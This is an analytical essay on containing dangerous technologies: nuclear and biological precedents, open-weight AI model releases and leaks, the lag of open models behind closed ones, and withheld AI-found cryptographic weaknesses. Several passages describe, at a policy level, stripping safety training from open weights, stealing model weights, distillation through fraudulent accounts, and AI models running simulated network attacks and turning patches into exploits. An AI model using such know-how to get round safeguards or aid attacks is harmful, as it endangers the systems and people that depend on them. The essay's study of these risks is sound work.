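Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, thinks that technologies normally spread and that nuclear weapons are the exception. In *The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023), he defines the "containment problem" as the tendency of technologies to spread widely and to have effects that nobody can predict or control. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025) gives several examples of such effects, including those of the phonograph. Thomas Edison meant it for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that most people just wanted to play music.

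Suleyman says technologies spread mainly because they get cheaper and easier to use. They also spread because countries compete with one another, companies want profits, and researchers share their results. He thinks AI and synthetic biology will be especially hard to contain because they have so many uses, improve so quickly, and let a few people do a great deal of harm. AI systems can also increasingly act on their own.

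Nuclear weapons lack most of these features. In *It's imperative*, a 2023 interview with Lily Jamali, Suleyman said they have been contained because they are expensive and complex to build and require handling dangerous radioactive materials. He also said, wrongly, that the number of nuclear powers had fallen from 11 to seven; there are nine. That error doesn't affect his explanation, which agrees with Bostrom's.

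The incentives Suleyman describes are real, but his history is less convincing as evidence for a law of technology. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly notes that he lists 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, all of which spread across the world. But a technology counts as general-purpose partly because it has spread across the economy, so the list leaves out technologies that people abandoned or restricted. One of his examples also weakens his argument. He mentions that refrigerator makers never meant to damage the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase these chemicals out and almost completely succeeded. The phase-out was easier because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes.

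Suleyman thinks that failing to contain the new technologies could lead to catastrophe, and that containing them could lead to a surveillance state. He thinks giving them up would be dangerous too, because stagnant societies tend to collapse. He concludes that containment looks impossible but "must be possible", though needing it is no reason to expect it to succeed. While announcing a Microsoft team to build superintelligence, he wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people could contain and align a system designed to keep getting smarter. He hopes to reduce the risk by building systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with limited autonomy. But he admits that less safe systems might develop faster, which gives competitors a reason not to copy him.

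### Biology after Asilomar

Biology is the closest real parallel to easily made atomic bombs, because organisms copy themselves and the equipment is getting cheaper. Bostrom notes that a weapon capable of killing billions in a single use could threaten civilisation even if it weren't very easy to make. He thinks civilisation might survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. If the same team could make a virus that could kill billions, he expects somebody would destroy civilisation within a few years.

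Russell uses biology in his slides to show that scientists can steer research. His main example is the conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The previous summer, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues had asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. Scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. About 140 people, mostly scientists, attended the conference to decide how the work could resume and agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk.

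| Level of containment | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Restricted entry, and safety cabinets for work that could release droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters, and air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards |
| High | Airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, and treatment of all air and waste |

They also proposed using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. This is containment by design, like a reactor that loses power as it heats up. They agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

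The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research in the field, turned these ideas into rules in 1976. It began to relax them within a few years, as experiments showed that the risks were smaller than many had feared. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria, and no one has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA.

Asilomar shows that scientists can pause promising work and resume it safely. It is weaker evidence that they can contain something dangerous, because most of the experiments turned out to be fairly safe. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The conference also did not address biological weapons. Soviet scientists attended while their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

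Russell's slides also cite American restrictions on changing human genes in ways that children inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but his case showed that a single researcher could break a rule that nearly everyone in his field accepted.

Laboratories can also fail without anyone breaking a rule on purpose. In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught the disease. She worked one floor above a university laboratory that studied the virus. Parker died in September. Her mother caught smallpox from her but survived, and doctors stopped the outbreak by tracing and vaccinating their contacts. Investigators matched the virus to the laboratory but never established how it reached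 Parker.

After that, laboratories around the world destroyed their smallpox stocks or handed them over, and by 1984 only two officially held any, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Controlling the material seemed to work as it does with plutonium. But in 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000 using DNA ordered by post. Guarding a material gives much less protection if skilled people can make it from published information.

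Suleyman recalls a seminar where a professor said that one person today probably has the capacity to kill a billion people, since a machine for printing DNA costs a few tens of thousands of dollars. This overstates how easy that would be, because making a virus from DNA and growing it takes practical skill, and making one more dangerous than natural viruses is harder still. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. In 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground with nerve gas instead.

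Bostrom suggests a more limited safeguard than universal surveillance. Laboratories could order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of owning the machines that make it. This would create a bottleneck that doesn't exist naturally, but it would work only while those companies could make DNA much more easily than everyone else.

In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror life unless strong evidence shows it is safe. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, but life uses only one version of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that the viruses and other microbes that keep bacteria in check couldn't attack it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. They thought nobody would be able to make one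 for at least ten years, and some of them had stopped their own work towards it.

The warning about mirror cells came at a much earlier stage of research than the 1974 warning about recombinant DNA, which came when the experiments were already possible. It also asked people to give up a technology with few known benefits that they couldn't get in other ways. AI has no such separation between dangerous and profitable research. A single laboratory could still ignore the warning, but making a mirror cell would take years of difficult work, which would give others time to notice and object.

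### Whether the urn is a good guide

Some critics doubt that technology is making destruction easier. One is the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) also warned against relying too much on governance. People also use new technology to defend themselves. Bostrom accepts this, and says a vulnerability ends once people have an affordable way to prevent the damage. But there may never be an affordable defence against a nuclear explosion, and one that arrives years after the weapon may be too late.

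Biology gives some support to both sides. In January 2020 scientists designed a vaccine against the new coronavirus within days of seeing its genetic sequence. Testing and manufacturing took until December, and by then more than a million people had died. Better air filters and disease monitoring could help against many germs, even ones no one had predicted.

Bostrom admits that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Surveillance would also lead to false accusations. If the system wrongly accused only one person in 10,000, it would accuse 800,000 innocent people worldwide. If there were 8,000 real plotters, that would be 100 innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support locking up innocent people in that proportion after a few great cities were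 destroyed.

A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends Bostrom against critics who think he simply recommends mass surveillance. The commenter correctly notes that Bostrom calls it necessary only if certain kinds of black ball exist, and that he explicitly doesn't judge whether it would be desirable overall. But the worry about surveillance remains, because Bostrom also argues that a black ball might give only hours or days of warning. The system might therefore have to exist beforehand, and people would have to accept the risk of tyranny without knowing whether the danger was real.

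His answer is to build the system but keep it mostly switched off, and to require several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic. This is possible, but the history of emergency powers gives little reason to trust that a government would leave such a system unused. Monitoring DNA orders or dangerous laboratories has much smaller drawbacks and doesn't require settling whether the whole hypothesis is true.

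One objection to Bostrom's urn is that inventions don't arrive from outside society. According to Issues in Science and Technology, historians of technology would similarly call Suleyman's image of waves simplistic. Governments and companies decide what to pay for, and the United States built enrichment plants in the 1940s because it was at war. Bostrom allows for some of this by suggesting that we imagine balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour, strings that tie some balls to others, and a crowd of people reaching in for gold, glory and citations. His definition also depends on society, since a technology that would devastate today's world might be harmless in one with different institutions.

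The objection is strongest for technologies that take a long, expensive programme to develop, because people can refuse to pay for them. These include mirror life, and leading AI models as long as training them stays expensive. The objection is weakest for easy bombs. If glass, metal and a battery were enough to make one, refusing to fund research could not keep the secret for long, and a physicist studying something different might discover it.

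## Open-weight AI models, which cannot be recalled

Training a leading AI model is much harder than making a bomb from glass and a battery would be, but copying a trained one is almost that easy. An open-weight model is a set of files, and anyone who has the files and suitable computers can run it without the developer's knowledge. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone with the weights can also undo most of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

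### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models. The largest had 65 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Meta published the code but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, where everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down.

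Meta asked websites to remove copies, and some did, but an unknown number remained on private computers. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. Three days later, a Stanford group published Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that it had trained to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The examples and training together cost less than $600. The group soon took its public demonstration offline because of the cost and the model's false statements, but other people could rebuild the model from the published data and code.

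Meta had made a leak likely by trusting so many people. If it had given the weights to 500 researchers, each with a 0.5% chance of passing them on, the chance of at least one leak would have been 92%. In June 2023 two American senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, to criticise the company's precautions. On 18 July Meta dropped those precautions and published Llama 2 for anyone to download, and it allowed most businesses to use the model. The timeline of important open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) starts with LLaMA, and most of its entries since 2025 are Chinese.

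The LLaMA leak is good evidence that a release can't be undone. Nobody has traced a major disaster to it, but LLaMA was weaker than the chatbots that anyone could already use online, so the leak is poor evidence about what happens when a dangerous model is released.

### Copying a model and building a second bomb

Meta trained the largest LLaMA model on 2,048 chips for about three weeks, or roughly a million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $2 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. The weights took up about 130 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in three hours. Kimi K3, a much larger model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). If each parameter takes half a byte, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes and still fits on an ordinary hard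 disk.

A reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat takes roughly two months to make enough plutonium for one bomb and more than a year and a half for ten, whereas someone with one copy of a model can make ten more in a day. Running the copies takes chips, but not necessarily much money. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus models, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

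Governments have sometimes recalled nuclear weapons and materials. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, and by June 1996 Ukraine had sent the last of the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia. In both cases the governments knew where the material was and could count it. Klyman and Piliero write that other countries can fairly easily notice someone moving reactors, fuel or centrifuges across a border. A person who promised to delete a copy of a model's weights could keep another, and no inspector could tell.

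In a *Foreign Affairs* article quoted by Gibbons, two experts wrote that the nuclear field "holds no comparable analog to the public release" of a potentially transformative capability that anyone can use and improve. The closest nuclear cases are probably the Smyth Report, which published knowledge, and the research reactors that the United States exported under Atoms for Peace. But readers of the report still had to build everything themselves, and a country with an imported reactor couldn't copy it for free or improve it for $600, the way the Stanford group improved LLaMA. The experts are therefore right about distribution, though LLaMA shows that a released model isn't necessarily transformative.

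American nuclear warheads have coded locks, called permissive action links, that stop anyone without the code from detonating the warhead. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, as wanting an AI equivalent that rivals would also choose to use. Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests is a poor substitute, because the person it is meant to stop can retrain the model.

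### How far behind the open models are

Since nobody can recall an open model, it matters how soon open models match the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

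The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so any figure depends on when it was measured. Raschka found lags at release of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3. These figures show no clear trend.

By June 2026, the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Some people had expected the lag to vanish, and Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one index to reach zero on 3 December 2026, the day of Raschka's measurement. Dborin did not take this projection very seriously because of the flat average. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives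 about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

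AISI ran its own tests, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It found a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks at its release, but still well below the strongest closed US models.

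| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, first part of 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

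Most of these lags are measured from the release of a closed model. Developers have their models before release and keep some of them private, so open models are further behind the best existing models than the table suggests.

### How long withholding can help

Suppose a company's model first shows a dangerous capability in month 0, and the company would normally release it to customers in month h. If open models follow L months after the release, the capability becomes available to everyone in month h + L. Now suppose the company waits until month d instead. Open developers who work independently will not be delayed at all. If they depend entirely on studying the released model and training on its outputs, they will be delayed by the full d − h months. Let s be the share of the delay that carries over to them. The open version then arrives in month

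T = h + L + s × (d − h)

If a company would normally release a model after one month but waits until month 7, and the lag is three months, the open version arrives in month 4 if s is 0, month 7 if s is a half and month 10 if s is 1. If s is 0, the company's last three months of waiting are useless, because anyone can already download a model with the same capability.

Setting T equal to d shows that the longest extra delay that still keeps the capability out of general use is L/(1 − s) months. For a lag of three months, that is three months if s is 0 and six if s is 0.5. For the cybersecurity lag of about six and a half months, it is about six and a half months if s is 0 and thirteen if s is 0.5. Nobody has measured s. A company also can't set d by itself, because a rival may release a similar closed model first, and open developers can learn from that model.

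AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. Whether three months is enough depends on how quickly defenders work. If they repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every two months, 35% are still vulnerable after three months and about 11% after six and a half, so an extra month is worth having. If a capability has no good defence, as may prove true of designing new pathogens, a delay only postpones the danger unless somebody uses the time to develop a defence.

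### Attempts to widen the gap

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would reduce its lag to almost nothing. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of protection. One useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave the protected computers, because the files are so large. At 10 megabits per second, a thief needs 13 days to extract 1.4 terabytes, and the company has that long to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was introducing limits of this kind. No leading American company has publicly confirmed the theft of its best model, though a competent thief might leave no evidence. Security also cannot contain the models that companies publish on purpose, which account for nearly all open models.

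Distillation is harder to stop because it looks like ordinary use. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might easily reach. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. They disagree about how large s is in the formula.

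So far the measures against distillation have not visibly affected how far open models lag behind closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after the accusations and was closer to the closed models at release than Kimi K3 had been. This is a single comparison, and if Moonshot used distilled data, it may have collected it before the measures began.

The American government has also tried to limit the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced American chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It is too early to see results. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between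 its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

That would matter, because the lag grows between releases. If an open developer is two months behind at each release and publishes every six months, its average lag is 2 + 6/2, or five months. If it publishes once a year, the average is eight. But other developers publish in the meantime, including American ones that the rule does not affect. Even if the rule had completely succeeded and there were no Chinese open models, the best open model in early December 2026 would have been Ergo, about six months behind, which is only double the actual lag.

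Earlier restrictions also give little reason to expect a large effect from the new rule. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet China has the best open model, which is three months behind the closed ones. China's share excludes chips that its companies rent abroad, so the new rule could do more than the old ones.

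A developer can also weaken a model before publishing it. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break in. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported that the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June in three simulated networks and refused none of the tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42. These tests measure whole attacks rather than exploit-writing alone, so Moonshot may have weakened that skill, but the model can still break into networks.

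### The case for openness

People who rely on an open model benefit from the same irreversibility that worries governments. AISI notes that a provider can't alter or discontinue an open model that is already in use, that companies can run it without sending their data to anyone, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases on phones with no signal.

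Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that critics should measure marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Their method is to name a specific threat, assess how large it is without open models and how good the existing defences are, then look for evidence of an increase and ask how hard it would be to defend against. Most of the earlier misuse studies they examined had left out some of these steps. For example, a study in which a chatbot explains something about a pathogen is weak evidence of marginal risk unless the researchers also check what a person could already find online.

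This is the right way to judge a single release, but it can miss a gradual build-up of risk. If every new model raises a risk by 5% over the last, each release looks harmless, but after twenty releases the risk is 2.65 times as high. Regulators would have to compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous one.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from the much slower process of organisations adopting those products and reorganising work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through important parts of the economy at a similar pace, which leaves time to adapt. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful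 models in few hands, because such policies need every capable developer to comply and leave society dependent on a few companies and unprepared if one model escapes. They would rather put defences where attacks arrive. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can check the sender and the links.

They argue persuasively that defences should not depend on every model behaving well. Their argument about slow adoption is weaker for crime, because criminals can adopt a tool without the compliance approval a hospital needs. *The Next Web* reported a dispute on this point in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The AI platform Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and its head, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack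 can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Another danger is concentrated control over computing power, data and platforms, which Makrehchi considers one of the most significant risks of AI. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone, because they too make decisions as individuals that could harm millions of people. Open models let others work without these companies' permission. They do much less to spread the power to train new models, which still takes enormous numbers of chips. A single company head can also make the decision to publish weights for everyone.

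### The evidence of harm so far

The clearest documented harm comes from open image and video models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. It has reported that offenders adapt freely available models to make these videos. A company that runs a closed model can block such requests and report the user, so releasing a model's weights adds a large risk here.

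The evidence on cyberattacks is less clear. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, and the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. Later that year Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that this prediction had failed, because he thought GLM-5.3 was about as capable and little had changed more than a month after its release. In late October, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert largely stood by this argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) but admitted he was nervous about it.

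He may have judged the outcome too early. The open model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165. AISI's tests suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closer to Mythos Preview, but its weights have been public only since November.

Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, gives one reason why so little has happened. Criminals use AI to write phishing messages and copy websites, but they do not need to look for new flaws because they still earn enough money from old ones that nobody has repaired. This could change quickly if finding new flaws becomes easier than using old ones.

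The best-documented AI espionage campaign used a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent the attack, but it let Anthropic see what was happening and ban the accounts. A developer can't see how its model is used on an attacker's own computer. The lack of known attacks with open models is therefore weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for closed models.

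The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security repair before the update reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned these repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to open a web page, though Lambert points out that the attacker would still have to get people to visit it. Firefox's developers could give attackers less time by sending out updates sooner. That is much harder for the makers of hospital equipment or industrial controls, because their customers may take months to install a repair.

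## AI capabilities that companies have held back

Besides keeping model weights private, some AI companies have temporarily withheld a finished model, or something a model discovered, from nearly everyone. OpenAI made the first widely discussed attempt to do this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model much weaker than today's chatbots.

### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February and explained that the company was holding back the full model because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word from the text of eight million web pages. OpenAI published a much smaller version and a paper about the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

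The company knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It wanted to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the timetable that followed.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model |
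|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for people building detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the staged release |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector |

Between release stages, OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse and let four research institutions study the larger versions of the model. On the forums, it found people discussing misuse but no working tools for it. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

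OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, but OpenAI thought a usable detector needed an accuracy of at least 99.9%, because false alarms can outnumber correct detections when few texts come from the model. Suppose the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, and that 1,000 of 100,000 articles came from the model. It would correctly flag 950 articles and wrongly flag 4,950, so about five in six flags would be wrong. With error rates of 0.1%, about nine in ten would be right.

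### What the delay achieved

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several developers of similar models chose not to release them. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. But two master's students at Brown University published their copy that August.

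The students had never worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that the computing cost about $50,000 and concluded that a great many people could do the same. They also argued that publishing such a model would help defenders, because these models were the best available tool for recognising machine-written text. Because one group decided to publish, the public had access to a model of GPT-2's full size after about six months instead of nine.

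The financial barrier soon fell too. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that OpenAI's training run cost about $43,000, and that by January 2026 a better model cost about $73 to train. That is a fall by a factor of roughly 2.5 every year. If a model first costs C to train, someone with a budget of B has to wait

log(C/B) / log(2.5)

years. For GPT-2 and a budget of $1,000 that is about four years. If the same rate held for a model that cost $100 million, a group with $1 million could train its equal after five years, even without a leak.

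OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that others had released larger models since August. As far as anyone knows, no serious harm followed the full release, so the delay probably prevented little. But it gave the field a procedure that other developers tried. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later, while serious research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years.

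### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

In 2026 companies began to withhold discoveries as well as models. The most important concerned public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and check each other's digital signatures. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough to break it. The older method, RSA, relies on the difficulty of factoring a huge number, while elliptic-curve methods rely on a problem about points on a curve. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics.

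In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected.

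Both companies had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. The government's existing timetable was much slower. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a June presidential order gave agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest.

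In the summer, Anthropic had chosen to publish its findings instead of withholding them. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. The company noted that neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing such a result does not harm defenders and lets other cryptographers check it, which is how people normally find out whether a method deserves trust.

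### What two separate discoveries imply

Two companies found such weaknesses within a short time, which suggests that others can too. Suppose a leading laboratory has a 5% chance of finding them in a given year if they are hard to find, and a 50% chance if they are fairly easy to find. One discovery multiplies the odds that they are fairly easy rather than hard to find by 10, and two independent discoveries multiply those odds by 100.

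The two were probably not fully independent, since researchers at both companies read the same papers and train similar models. That weakens the calculation but is little reassurance, because laboratories elsewhere read those papers too. In 1939, physicists in Paris and New York likewise discovered within weeks of each other that fission releases neutrons. Anthropic and OpenAI both point out that other countries also have AI laboratories. Open models are a few months behind closed ones in general ability, so secrecy can give defenders time but can't be expected to stop the knowledge from spreading.

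How much time defenders need depends on what they are protecting. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. If data must stay secret for x years, the switch to new cryptography takes y years, and an attack becomes available in z years, the data are in danger when

x + y > z

A hospital that needs to keep its records secret for ten years and takes two years to switch encryption is safe only if the attack is at least 12 years away, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and read it later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing this, and nobody can retrieve those recordings. Signatures on software updates are easier to protect, because a forgery is useful only while computers still accept the old kind. The old signatures don't need to stay secure after the switch, so it is enough to finish switching before the attack arrives.

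The new standards also carry some risk. The main ones rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published research that it said lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Outside cryptographers found the work interesting but saw no threat to anything in use, and the companies say the withheld weaknesses are unrelated. Defenders should still move to the new standards, since a known weakness is more serious than a theoretical one, but they would be wise to build systems that let them change algorithms again.

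### How a warning gives clues

On 2 December, the NSA told operators of secret networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and published guidance listing methods to remove. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the early reactions. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought, while RSA might do as a stopgap. He also reasoned that the attack must work on ordinary computers, because nobody had mentioned progress in building quantum ones.

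If he is right, anyone hoping to rediscover the attack now knows roughly where to look and that the search can succeed. Soviet physicists drew similar conclusions from what the Americans left out of their publications. The government could hardly have avoided giving such a hint about the attack, because urging people to replace a method suggests that something is wrong with it.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) objects that the public learned too little. NIST's statement named no algorithms, and as far as he understands, the experts who know more are sworn to secrecy. He says administrators are therefore acting on rumours. A rushed replacement costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk.

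He is right that administrators need to know what to replace first. Naming the algorithm would also help attackers, but less now that outsiders have made a plausible guess. Some defenders are not waiting for it to be named. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reports that Google's Chrome browser plans to stop trusting certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for a website's identity) that use one of the suspected curves.

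### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, had already set off a race between disclosure and repair in October. The flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server.

PHP's developers had known about one of the critical bugs since an outside audit found it in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server, and each possible fix threatened to break other software. The small security team worked by consensus and kept stopping and restarting its work. This year a team at the security firm Calif developed working attacks with help from AI, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). The risk had seemed theoretical in 2024 but became practical because the missing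 steps had become easier to find.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | An audit finds one of the flaws, and no repair follows |
| August 2026 | A review by AI companies brings the flaws serious attention |
| 21 October | After an early leak, PHP publishes emergency fixes |
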